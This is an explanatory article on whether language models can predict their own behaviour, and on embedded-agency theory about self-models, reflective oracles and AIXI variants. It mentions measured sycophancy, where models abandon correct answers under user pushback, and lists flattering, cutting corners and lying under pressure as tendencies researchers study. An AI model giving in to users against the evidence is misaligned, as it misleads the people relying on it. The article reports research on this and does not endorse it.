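# How well language models predict their own behavior, and whether any agent can fully model itself

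## What it means for a system to model or predict itself

A self-model is the part of a system that represents the system's own behavior, state or workings. Someone who knows that she gets short-tempered before lunch has one, and so does a chess program that budgets its remaining time by estimating how long its own search will take. Two lines of research examine how good a self-model can be. Since 2024, researchers have been asking language models what they would do on a given input, then running them on that input to check. An older body of theory, embedded agency, concerns any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Its proponents argue that such an agent cannot have a complete model of its world, because the model would have to include the agent.

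### What a language model does

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Common words are single tokens, and rare words are split into fragments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which one common scheme splits into "high" and "est". For Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The model receives a number for each token rather than its letters, so it can spell "highest" only if it learned the spelling in training.

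A language model turns its input into probabilities using its weights (or parameters), a list of millions to more than a trillion numbers. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over text, often trillions of tokens, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to make the token that really came next more probable. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents but rather bad at following instructions, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the model's behavior. Experimenters also use it, sometimes to give a model a new habit and sometimes to teach it to answer questions about the habits it has.

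A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the text so far and produces the next token. Each layer of the network works on numbers produced by the layer before it, called activations or hidden states. The software then appends the new token to the text and starts another pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes. The weights determine the probability of any such answer, but no single pass computes the whole answer.

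How the software picks each token depends on the temperature, a setting for randomness. At 0 it goes for the most probable token every time. At higher settings less probable tokens get their chance, and the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. (Even at 0, Anthropic warns, identical inputs may produce different outputs.)

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once, which Anthropic compares to working memory. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. Talking to a model does not change its weights, so anything it reports about itself has to come from what training left in the weights, from text in the window, or from its current activations. Researchers disagree about how much comes from each.

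Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Each step joins the text in the context window, where later passes can build on it. A model can therefore do over many passes what it could not do in one.

### The Mount Fuji item

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) illustrates self-prediction with the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". Suppose a tester asks a model to complete it and the model answers "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the tester asks the same model what the second character of its response would have been if it had been asked to complete that sentence. The correct prediction is "u".

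The prediction is correct only because of what this particular model does. "Everest" would finish the sentence just as well, and a model that would have written "Everest" ought to predict "v". Knowing about mountains narrows the options but doesn't determine which one the model would write. The tester grades the prediction against the model's behavior, which anyone can observe by running the model.

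The test asks for the second character of the model's response because asking for the response itself would not test self-prediction. The model could ignore the hypothetical wording, complete the sentence as usual and be right every time, without representing anything about itself. Asking for a property of the response requires an extra step. Binder and colleagues also used other properties, such as whether the number a model would give is even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They did not allow chain of thought, on the hypothesis that basic introspective abilities do not depend on it. Allowing it would also let a model write "Fuji" and copy out the second letter, which would test only spelling.

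Binder and colleagues speculate that a model could get to "u" in a single forward pass through self-simulation, in which earlier layers compute the answer the model would have given and later layers extract its second letter, so that only the letter comes out. Their evidence is about behavior, and they did not look at the activations. A model might instead have learned regularities about systems of its kind, such as a preference for famous mountains, and guess from those. An outsider could guess from them equally well, so experimenters compare self-prediction with cross-prediction, in which a second model trains on records of the target model's behavior and then predicts it.

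A single correct prediction is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because letters are easy to guess. Over many predictions, a model's score should be compared with the score it could reach without any self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues use as their baseline the score from always giving the most common answer to each type of question. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" is right 80% of the time, so the model's self-predictions must be right more than 80% of the time to count as a success.

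Predictions are compared with the model's answers at temperature 0, where it gives practically the same answer every time. At temperature 1, the target is a distribution of answers. *Looking Inward* gives the example of a model that, when asked to name an animal, outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfectly calibrated prediction of the second character would assign 70% to "a". Testers may have to work with distributions more often, because Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0, according to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5.1*.

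### What a self-model can be about

The Mount Fuji item concerns one answer to one prompt. People mostly want to know about a model's dispositions, meaning its tendencies across many situations, such as whether it tends to flatter, cut corners, or lie under pressure. A disposition is measured as a rate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user against the evidence. For each academic subject in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, they record how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Then they ask the model to estimate that rate.

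Self-simulation is of little use for predicting how often a model does something. A forward pass might contain the answer "Fuji", but the rate at which a model caves in on, say, law questions depends on many conversations, none of which is taking place when the model is asked about it. The model needs something more like a summary of itself. Fine-tuning can apparently supply one in some cases. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models into habits such as risk-seeking decisions and found that the models could describe these habits when asked.

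A system can also model its internal computation, meaning the activations that lead to its answer. Behavior alone cannot show whether a report about this computation is right, so the experimenter has to know the internal state by other means. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic sets the state himself by adding a vector that represents a known concept to the model's activations, a technique he calls concept injection. He then asks whether the model notices an injected thought.

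Success with one of these targets may not carry over to the others. As Lindsey points out, a model can get a sum right but describe the wrong procedure for it. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard network design for language models, may only be repeating its training text. Even a perfect record on items like Mount Fuji would not show whether a model can describe its internal computation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) observe that a model that simulates its own answer uses its internal states but need not represent them *as* its states. They compare this with a model that judges whether a review is positive, which also relies on its activations but is not usually considered to be introspecting.

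Researchers define "introspection" differently. For Binder and colleagues, a model introspects when it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the same training data and the same question, does not report. Singh and colleagues ask for more, requiring an internal representation that is about the model's other representations. A result can therefore meet one definition and fail the other even when the experiment was done correctly.

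### Partial and complete self-models

A self-model is complete if it leaves nothing out, and partial otherwise. Completeness is different from accuracy. A model that answered every second-character question correctly would have a perfectly accurate self-model, but only of a very small part of itself.

A model the size of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in Binder and colleagues' experiments, could not come close to reading a list of its own weights. It has about 70 billion of them. The newest models have a window of one million tokens, which holds about 3.5 million characters, or one character for every 20,000 weights. This argument applies only to a complete list of the weights, however, and a system might have a much shorter description that still fully specifies it.

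Even the full list would not amount to full self-knowledge. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. By the same reasoning, a language model with its weights on file would not know how it completes the sentence about the mountain unless something ran those weights. "Complete" can therefore mean a description that omits no part of the system, or knowledge of everything that follows from that description, which is much harder to achieve.

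The theory concerns embedded agents, a term that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game, interacts with it only through a screen and controller, and can hold all of it in his mind without thinking about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent. She lives inside the world she is trying to affect, is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and would have to predict her own choices as part of predicting it. People are also embedded agents, and so is a language model on a server, though the paper is about agents in general.

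### Some self-knowledge and complete self-knowledge

Experiments suggest that language models have some self-knowledge, but according to the theory, an embedded agent cannot have complete self-knowledge. Both can be true, just as a person can know how they take their coffee without knowing what their neurons are doing. Four positions recur in the dispute over exactly what the theory rules out and whether the partial self-knowledge in the experiments is about the particular model that reports it.

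Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent cannot have a complete model of itself, because the model would have to be as big as the whole agent. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, and later Jan Leike with Taylor and Fallenstein, argue that consistent self-prediction is possible in theory for idealized agents that can consult a "reflective oracle", a device that answers at random when any fixed answer would make itself false. Binder and colleagues argue that language models can know themselves better than others can, because a model has privileged access, meaning it can learn about itself in a way that an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. Blandfort and Pawar argue that language models' self-reports are generic, because they describe AI assistants in general and fit other models about as well as the one that gives them.

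Binder and colleagues' findings conflict directly with Blandfort and Pawar's, but Binder and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction on short answers to single prompts, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates. A model could have privileged access to whether it would write "Fuji" and only a generic idea of how often it gives in to pushback. Other results from 2026 don't fit this distinction as neatly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behavior more than other models' explanations did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such advantage for two models of about eight billion weights each. When both were trained on the same claims about how one of them behaves, the other model judged new claims about that behavior equally well.

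## The argument that an agent cannot hold a full model of itself

Demski and Garrabrant give two arguments against complete self-models. The first is that an agent has too little room for a full model of itself. The second, about self-reference, is that making a model can change the thing modeled, sometimes so that no model can be correct. Both depend on the difference between Alexei, who plays a video game, and Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to affect.

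### Alexei and Emmy

Alexei can treat the game as a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. If he doesn't know which game he is playing, he keeps every possible game in his mind and discards those that don't match the screen. He may be unsure which game it is, but he can work out what each possible game would do in response to any sequence of presses.

Demski and Garrabrant call an agent dualistic if it stands outside its world, as Alexei does, and they find the same assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency. Their main example is AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that no computer could run and that considers every environment a computer could simulate.

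Emmy is part of her world, so which action she takes is one more fact about it, and she has no separate function that maps her actions to outcomes. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, let alone one for every way it might be. Such a model would also have to include her.

### The size argument

Written out as steps, the argument runs:

1. Emmy is part of her world.
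2. A model of the world in every detail includes a model of each of its parts in every detail.
3. So a model of Emmy's world in every detail includes a model of Emmy in every detail.
4. A model of Emmy in every detail would have to be as big as the whole of Emmy.
5. Emmy's model of her world has to fit inside Emmy, together with whatever else she needs in order to think and act.
6. So Emmy cannot have a model of her world, or of herself, in every detail.

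Demski and Garrabrant put it more briefly: "An agent can't fit inside its own head."

Counting states makes step 4 more precise. Suppose an agent has 10 bits of memory and uses 6 of them to record what state its memory is in. Ten bits can be in 1,024 states, but 6 bits can hold only 64 different records. On average, 16 states share each record, and the agent cannot tell them apart from the record alone. To give each state its own record, the agent would need all 10 bits, leaving none to record anything about the rest of the world.

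The count assumes that memory is finite and that the agent could be in any of its states. An infinite object can contain an exact copy of itself, as some fractals do. If the agent's memory followed a simple pattern, a short description could capture all of it, and some programs can print their own full source code. Step 4 is therefore the step most open to question. It is secure for an agent that must keep track of its own state, whatever that state is, but less secure for a fixed description of how the agent works.

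Other writers had reached the size argument by thinking about physics. Reviewing the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, John Maynard Smith argues that no calculator could predict the whole future, because one smaller than the universe could not contain the necessary information. He adds that only the universe itself can, in some sense, "know" what it will do.

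Emmy can still have a rough model of herself. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of planning a drive through a city you have never visited. You plan the route without planning each step, and trust your future self to handle the rest. Much of what people know about themselves is probably rough in this way, and so is a language model's estimate of how often it gives in to pushback.

### When every hypothesis is false

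Alexei learns by elimination, starting with all the possible games, including the one he is playing. Statisticians use the term realizability for the condition that an agent gives the truth some probability before it sees any evidence. Game theorists say that such an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth. By the size argument, Emmy's beliefs don't contain one, because each of her hypotheses leaves something out.

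One guarantee survives. Suppose that Emmy gives each hypothesis *h* a starting probability π(*h*), and updates by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted well. Her overall probability for a run of evidence *e* is an average of what her hypotheses predicted, weighted by their starting probabilities. It is therefore at least as large as the contribution of any single hypothesis:

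P(*e*) ≥ π(*h*) · *h*(*e*)

Now penalize every prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so that surprises cost a lot. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

penalty of Emmy ≤ penalty of *h* + log(1/π(*h*))

If Emmy gave a hypothesis a starting probability of one in a thousand, her total penalty will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than about 10 bits, no matter how long she keeps predicting. (The penalty for predicting one toss of a fair coin is 1 bit.) This holds even if the hypothesis is false. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts whom Emmy trusts to different degrees, and she will do nearly as well as the best of them.

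Even the best hypothesis an agent considers may be bad. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads two thirds of the time and that it lands heads one third of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. When heads are ahead by 20, the agent's odds are about a million to one that the coin favors heads. Tails will eventually catch up, and the agent will be back at even odds. Later, tails will be ahead by 20, and the agent will be equally confident of the opposite. It will keep switching between the two hypotheses forever, because the lead in a long series of fair tosses keeps changing.

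The agent is also miscalibrated. During its confident periods it expects heads either about 67% or about 33% of the time, but gets them 50% of the time. Over 10,000 tosses, its penalty will typically be about 800 bits higher than that of someone who knows the coin is fair, though the guarantee still holds. With even starting odds, the agent's penalty is never more than 1 bit higher than that of either of its two hypotheses.

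Demski and Garrabrant list other problems that can arise without realizability. Estimates of an average may be arbitrarily bad, estimates of hidden quantities may be bad, and attempts to find out what causes what may fail. The guarantee also covers only predictions. They report that the existing proofs that AIXI's actions perform well all assume realizability.

They object to AIXI because it defines rational behavior using an agent much bigger than its world, and Emmy's problems are different in kind from the one AIXI solves. Their objection is not that nobody could run AIXI. They compare themselves to a theorist who tells a programmer that an abstract model was never supposed to run, only to help people understand things that do.

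### Knowing the rules but not what follows from them

Demski and Garrabrant qualify the size argument by allowing that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics without being able to work out much of what follows from it. On that reading, the agent cannot hold a detailed picture of everything that happens, but it might still hold a compact set of rules that generate those events.

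The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and determine the result of perfect play, but someone can know the rules without knowing that result. Uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes is called logical uncertainty. Alexei has none, but Emmy might be certain which universe she is in and still be unsure about most of what happens there, including what she will do next.

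Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what the agent is certain of, so an ideal reasoner who knew the rules of chess would also know the result of perfect play. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an ideal reasoner who knew its own source code would know its own action.

Letting the agent assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and update them whenever it proves something, does not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant appeal to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says, roughly, that no computable set of rules can correctly settle every statement in a system rich enough for arithmetic. Similarly, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with everything such a system implies. An agent that can compute its beliefs therefore has to start from inconsistent ones, and none of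 its hypotheses is correct. As it proves more true statements, its beliefs swing wildly instead of settling down, much like those of the agent with the fair coin.

Human mathematicians seem to hold sensible opinions about unproved conjectures. Demski and Garrabrant take this as a sign that good reasoning under logical uncertainty exists and that theory has yet to describe it. Garrabrant and colleagues attempted such a theory in 2016 with "logical induction". Beliefs usually count as rational if nobody can offer you a set of bets on which you are bound to lose. An agent that doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs will fail this test, because someone who has worked out more of them can always exploit it. Logical induction relaxes the test, roughly by counting only bets that rely on consequences that are quick to compute.

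### The map and the road builders

An agent with unlimited memory and speed would avoid the problems above, but Demski and Garrabrant's argument from self-reference would still apply to it. They ask the reader to imagine mapping the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. If the map shows the road passing north of the lake, they will take it south. The cartographer can know everything about the terrain, the budget and the builders' intentions and still not produce an accurate map, because the builders will depart from whatever route it shows. Demski and Garrabrant say that mapping is fine as long as the world "holds still".

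A few lines of Python do the same:

```python
prediction = input("What will I print? ")
if prediction == "0":
    print("1")
else:
    print("0")
```

The program reads a prediction of its own output. If the prediction is "0", it prints 1. If the prediction is "1" or anything else, it prints 0. So any prediction typed into the program is wrong.

The program involves no randomness, and anyone who sees what the user types can predict what it will print. Only the user, whose prediction is the program's input, cannot predict the output correctly.

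Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, applies the same argument to a much stronger predictor. A machine has a red bulb and a blue bulb, and exactly one will light at noon. A superintelligence knows every law of physics and how the machine works, has unlimited computing power and lives in a fully deterministic universe. At 11:59 it must press a red or a blue button to record its prediction. A simple circuit detects which button it pressed and lights the other bulb, so the recorded prediction is always wrong, even though the superintelligence knows about the circuit.

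The trap works only if the predictor is part of the same world as the machine, the prediction reaches the machine, and the machine acts against it. If the superintelligence had kept its prediction to itself, it could have been right. If the machine instead did whatever the superintelligence predicted, every prediction would be right. In the Python program, replacing everything after the first line with `print(prediction)` has that effect. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor that shares what it knows can control an agent that acts as predicted, by choosing which prediction to tell it.

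Takács concludes that self-prediction by a physical agent is "objectively impossible". She reasons that once a prediction influences the system it is about, predictor and system form a single system, so the predictor has to predict itself. The paradox shows only that no predictor can be right about everything in its world if that world contains a contrary device that receives its predictions. Someone who predicts at night that she will have coffee in the morning, and then has it, has correctly predicted her own behavior.

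The experiments on language models mostly avoid the problem of a prediction changing the behavior it predicts. When Binder and colleagues asked a model for the second character of its answer, the model produced the answer itself in a separate conversation, where it could not see the prediction, so the prediction could not affect the answer. If a model saw its prediction first and tended to contradict it, making the prediction could change the answer and so make the prediction wrong.

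Keeping a prediction secret is more complicated for an agent that is predicting a world that includes itself. The encyclopedia entry *Self-Prediction* finds no logical obstacle to predicting someone else's decision, but notes that if A predicts what B will decide and resolves not to tell him, she must also predict that she won't change her mind and tell him. That is a prediction about herself, which the infinite regress argument discussed in the entry is supposed to make impossible.

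The same problem arises in games between agents, even when nobody announces anything. If two players of rock-paper-scissors both want to win and can predict each other better than chance, each player's response to a prediction can make the other's prediction wrong. Game theory's solution is for each to play every move with probability one third, so neither can exploit the other. Reflective oracles, which also randomize, extend this solution to agents that reason about each other.

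### Popper, and Orseau and Ring

Popper argued against self-prediction in a two-part 1950 article on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics. He rejected the idea that a sufficiently well-informed scientist could calculate every future event in advance. According to Takács, who quotes the article and Popper's later book, Popper required the predictor to be a physical part of the system it predicts, which in effect makes it an embedded agent. He saw a physical obstacle and a logical one to such prediction, and he based the logical one on Gödel's theorem. He also argued that once a system acquires information about its predictor, its behavior comes to depend on the predictor's, so the predictor would have to predict its own behavior.

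*Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post by naimisha_forest, quotes the preface to a 1957 book, where Popper extended the claim to any scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine". He claimed that none can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The post illustrates a simpler version of this idea with the internet. If someone in 1957 had a clear idea of what the internet would be and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery.

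Popper took this to show that the universe as a whole is not deterministic, but Takács notes that most later authors draw the weaker conclusion that determinism does not guarantee complete predictability. The Python program supports the weaker conclusion, since it is deterministic and still makes every prediction it receives wrong. Demski and Garrabrant's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns how an agent in Emmy's position should reason, whether or not her world is deterministic.

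The closest forerunner of their work is Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), which formally defines a measure of intelligence for an agent computed by its environment. The environment runs the agent's program, determines how much computation it gets, and can rewrite or destroy it, whereas in earlier definitions the agent ran on a separate machine and the environment could not affect it. In one example, the agent is a patch of cells in a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. It scores 1 for each step that a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives, and 0 otherwise. Patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best agent is the starting patch expected to keep it intact the longest.

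When an environment contains an agent's code, the rewards can depend on that code. Orseau and Ring observe that for any such agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can match all others in the long run in every environment.

They also saw that an embedded agent affects its environment whenever it computes anything, so calculating the consequences of its own actions "implies a self-referential computation". Their definition avoids this problem by scoring every possible starting program, up to a maximum length, on its expected performance in the environment and picking the one with the highest score. That program models itself only if doing so improves its expected performance. Demski and Garrabrant object that this judges the agent from the standpoint of a superintelligent designer who looks at the world from outside and selects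 an agent to put into it. Emmy cannot take that standpoint, they argue, because she has to work out how to think from inside the world.

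## Theories in which an agent predicts its own actions

The argument from self-reference assumes that a predictor gives one definite answer, which a contrary device then makes false. Since 2015 a small group of theorists has defined agents that avoid this problem and proved that the agents can predict their own behavior without contradiction. Most are modified versions of AIXI, the idealized agent that Demski and Garrabrant criticize for not being part of its environment.

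### What AIXI leaves out

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, takes an action in each cycle and receives an observation and a reward. It gives a weight to every environment that a program could generate, and each extra bit in the environment's shortest program halves that weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose optimally later. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) treats AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to aim at, much as chess programs approximate a complete search of the game.

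AIXI has no hypotheses about its own actions and treats them as inputs that it can set freely. It is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains a second AIXI. When two AIXIs meet, each therefore lacks a "grain of truth", meaning that its hypotheses don't include the environment it is actually in, and neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

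The most direct repair is to let the agent predict the whole history, including its own actions, as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyze this agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The process that generates the agent's actions is still not among its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They then place the agent in a very simple environment, where the reward always equals the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably sure of this rule.

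The proof does not show that Joint AIXI would fail when it chooses its own actions, because nobody knows whether it would ever choose a sequence that makes it fail. The failure also depends on the agent's probabilities adding up to less than 1, which can happen because some programs stop producing output. When Wyeth and Hutter rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the agent learns every deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions.

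### Reflective oracles

A more thorough solution came from research on games. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's code. If each could work out what the other will show, the loser would always switch, so no pair of moves is consistent. If each runs the other's program, neither finishes, because the first runs a copy of the second, which runs a copy of the first, and so on.

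Their solution is a device that any program can consult, including the programs it answers questions about. A query consists of a program and a number *q* between 0 and 1, and it asks whether the program's chance of printing 1 is greater than *q*. For programs that always finish and print 0 or 1, the device has to follow three rules:

- If the chance is greater than *q*, it answers yes.
- If the chance is less than *q*, it answers no.
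- If the chance is exactly *q*, it may answer at random, with any probability.

A device that follows these rules for every such program is a reflective oracle.

A version of the contrary program from the previous section asks the oracle whether *p*, the program's chance of printing 1, is greater than one half. It prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The program can ask about itself because a program can contain its own code.

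If *p*, the probability that the program prints 1, is greater than one half, the oracle always answers yes. The program then always prints 0, so *p* is 0, a contradiction. If *p* is less than one half, the oracle always answers no and the program always prints 1, so *p* is 1, another contradiction. That leaves *p* = ½, where the oracle may answer at random. If it answers yes with probability *r*, the program prints 1 with probability 1 − *r*. So 1 − *r* = ½, and *r* is also one half. With these values, the oracle's answers are consistent with the program's behavior.

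Here *p* is one half only because the program's query used that threshold. If the query is instead whether the program's chance is greater than 0.4, the same reasoning gives *p* = 0.4, and the oracle has to answer yes 60% of the time.

The contrary program in the previous section could falsify any prediction because the prediction had to be a digit. In this theory, the oracle gives the correct probability of each digit, and self-prediction means knowing those probabilities. The digit that comes out on a given run can't be predicted because it depends on a coin toss.

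Finding consistent answers for one program is easy, but an oracle must be consistent for all programs at once, and its answers about one program can depend on its answers about others. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists, but their proof doesn't show how to build one.

They then use the oracle to make an agent. Suppose it can choose between action 0 and action 1, with expected values *u*₀ and *u*₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a small program that prints 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2 and queries the oracle about whether this probability is more than one half. With values of 0.6 and 0.8, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action 1. The agent never has to simulate anyone, even if the environment that determines those values contains other agents using the same oracle. In Matching Pennies, the only consistent outcome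 is that both players show heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that their agents always play a Nash equilibrium, even without being told that the world contains other players.

The oracle's answers are partly arbitrary for programs that may never finish. If a program prints 1 half the time and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may answer as if its chance of printing 1 were anything from one half to one.

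In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein built a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include programs that consult a reflective oracle. The agent is itself such a program, so its hypotheses include worlds containing other agents of its kind. They also proved that an ordinary computer can approximate one of these oracles. If the computer runs long enough, its estimates get arbitrarily close to the oracle's probabilities, but it can't compute how close they are at any given time.

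*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) addresses a gap in that work. Since 1993, game theorists had looked for a large set of strategies that always includes a player's own best strategy when that player thinks the others are using strategies from the set. Adding a missing best strategy doesn't solve the problem, because the other players then have to take it into account, which changes their best strategies, and those may be missing too. Several theorists had proved that no set could have this property along with certain other reasonable ones. Wyeth and colleagues' set has the property and contains every computable strategy. One of the best-known impossibility proofs doesn't apply to it, because that proof assumes that for each randomizing strategy, the set contains a deterministic one that could pass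 for it. Some strategies that consult the oracle have no such deterministic counterpart.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

An agent that is still thinking may also want to predict what it will conclude. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction, introduced in the previous section as a theory of uncertainty about mathematical statements, covers this case. Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor could run on an ordinary computer, though far too slowly to be useful.

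*Logical Induction* (2016) examines a sentence about the inductor itself: "On a certain future day, the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 0.5." If the probability on that day is 0.4, the sentence is true and should have had a higher probability. If it is 0.6, the sentence is false and should have had a lower one. The contrary program has the same structure, and in both cases the conflict disappears only at the threshold.

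The inductor handles the sentence by not relying on the exact digits of its future probability. Given that this future probability is exactly 0.5, the inductor assigns the sentence a very low probability, because the sentence would then be false. Given only that it is extremely close to 0.5, the inductor assigns the sentence a probability of about 0.5, because the sentence could be true or false.

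With ordinary sentences, the inductor trusts its future beliefs. Even if it now considers a conjecture unlikely, it assigns the conjecture a probability of at least 95% conditional on later giving it more than 95%. It expects to change its mind only for good reasons. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, adds that inductors can have accurate beliefs about their current beliefs without paradox. In its version of the trust result, the inductor has access to its future beliefs only at limited precision.

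Thus neither reflective oracles nor logical inductors give an exact, definite answer at the one point where giving it would make it false, but both are accurate everywhere else.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI chooses its next action by planning all the later ones. People usually just make a choice now, with some idea of how they will probably behave afterwards. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, does the same. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule by which it picks actions. For each available action, it estimates the total reward if it takes that action now and then behaves as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

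Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead, but its self-model learns from what it does. At first, the self-model might predict aimless behavior, and the agent improves on that by one good choice. Later, the self-model predicts an agent that makes good one-step choices, and choosing well given that prediction amounts to planning two steps ahead. If this continued indefinitely, Self-AIXI would end up acting like AIXI without ever searching through long plans. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this matters for practical systems, because searching takes a lot of computation, and programs often reduce it by learning to predict what a search would have chosen.

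Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under conditions that they didn't show could hold. One was that the policies Self-AIXI considers include its actual policy, which is the grain of truth condition again. Wyeth and colleagues met this condition using a reflective oracle, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) did so independently in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

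A second condition is, roughly, that the agent's predictions of its own later behavior are not much worse after actions it rarely takes than after its usual ones. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this would hold in all but exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture by constructing an environment, and a way of measuring program length, for which Self-AIXI never converges to AIXI even though it has a grain of truth.

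For example, suppose that in each round an agent can either take $30 and end the round, or walk into a room with a button that pays $100. The agent cares only about the current round. Once in the room, it would certainly press the button, since there is nothing better to do there. But its self-model gives only a 20% chance that it would. Walking in therefore looks worth $20, so the agent takes the $30 in every round. Its self-model predicts this correctly, and because the agent never enters the room, it gets no evidence against its false belief about the button. AIXI would plan both steps, so it would walk in and collect $100.

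Looking two steps ahead would fix this example, but a longer row of rooms would bring the problem back. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the problem can occur at any fixed planning depth, and that it goes away if the agent plans further and further ahead as time passes.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes another fix, having Self-AIXI take a random action a small fraction of the time. In the example, the agent would sometimes wander into the room, press the button and learn that it is an agent that presses buttons. The paper proves that this version of Self-AIXI eventually does nearly as well as possible, without the conditions that Catt and colleagues needed. However, Meulemans and colleagues warn that random exploration can permanently disable an agent.

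### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI has a self-model, but it keeps what it believes about itself apart from what it believes about the world. Meulemans and colleagues consider it a dualistic agent for that reason. In their own theory, each hypothesis is a complete "universe", which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its observations and rewards. The agent starts with a weight *w*(*u*) for each universe *u*, and its overall prediction ρ is the weighted average:

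ρ(history) = sum over all *u* of *w*(*u*) · *u*(history)

The prediction ρ splits into two parts, which take turns as the history unfolds:

- The self-model, ρ(next action | history so far), gives the probability of each action the agent might take next.
- The environment model, ρ(next observation | history so far, action), gives the probability of what the agent will see if it takes a given action.

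After each action and each observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the weight it gives each possible universe. Its own action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about everything else in that universe.

Suppose an agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent considers two universes equally likely. In the first, each player independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second, with probability 0.1.

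The self-model gives a 50% chance of cooperating. If the agent cooperates, the first universe becomes 90% likely, and the chance that the copy cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, that chance is 0.18. The agent's expected score is therefore 0.82 × 3 = 2.46 points if it cooperates and 0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.72 if it defects, so it cooperates. With separate beliefs, as in Self-AIXI, the copy's chance of cooperating would be 50% whatever the agent did, and the expected score would be 1.5 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting.

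Many decision theorists would object that the agent should still defect, because its choice has no effect on the copy's choice and defecting earns more reward in each of the two universes. Meulemans and colleagues reply that the objection treats the choice as an intervention from outside. They argue that an embedded agent's choice is an event in its universe, and that ignoring what it reveals about similar agents makes predictions worse. The dispute is over which probabilities the agent should use when it acts, so the split into a self-model and an environment model doesn't depend on who is right.

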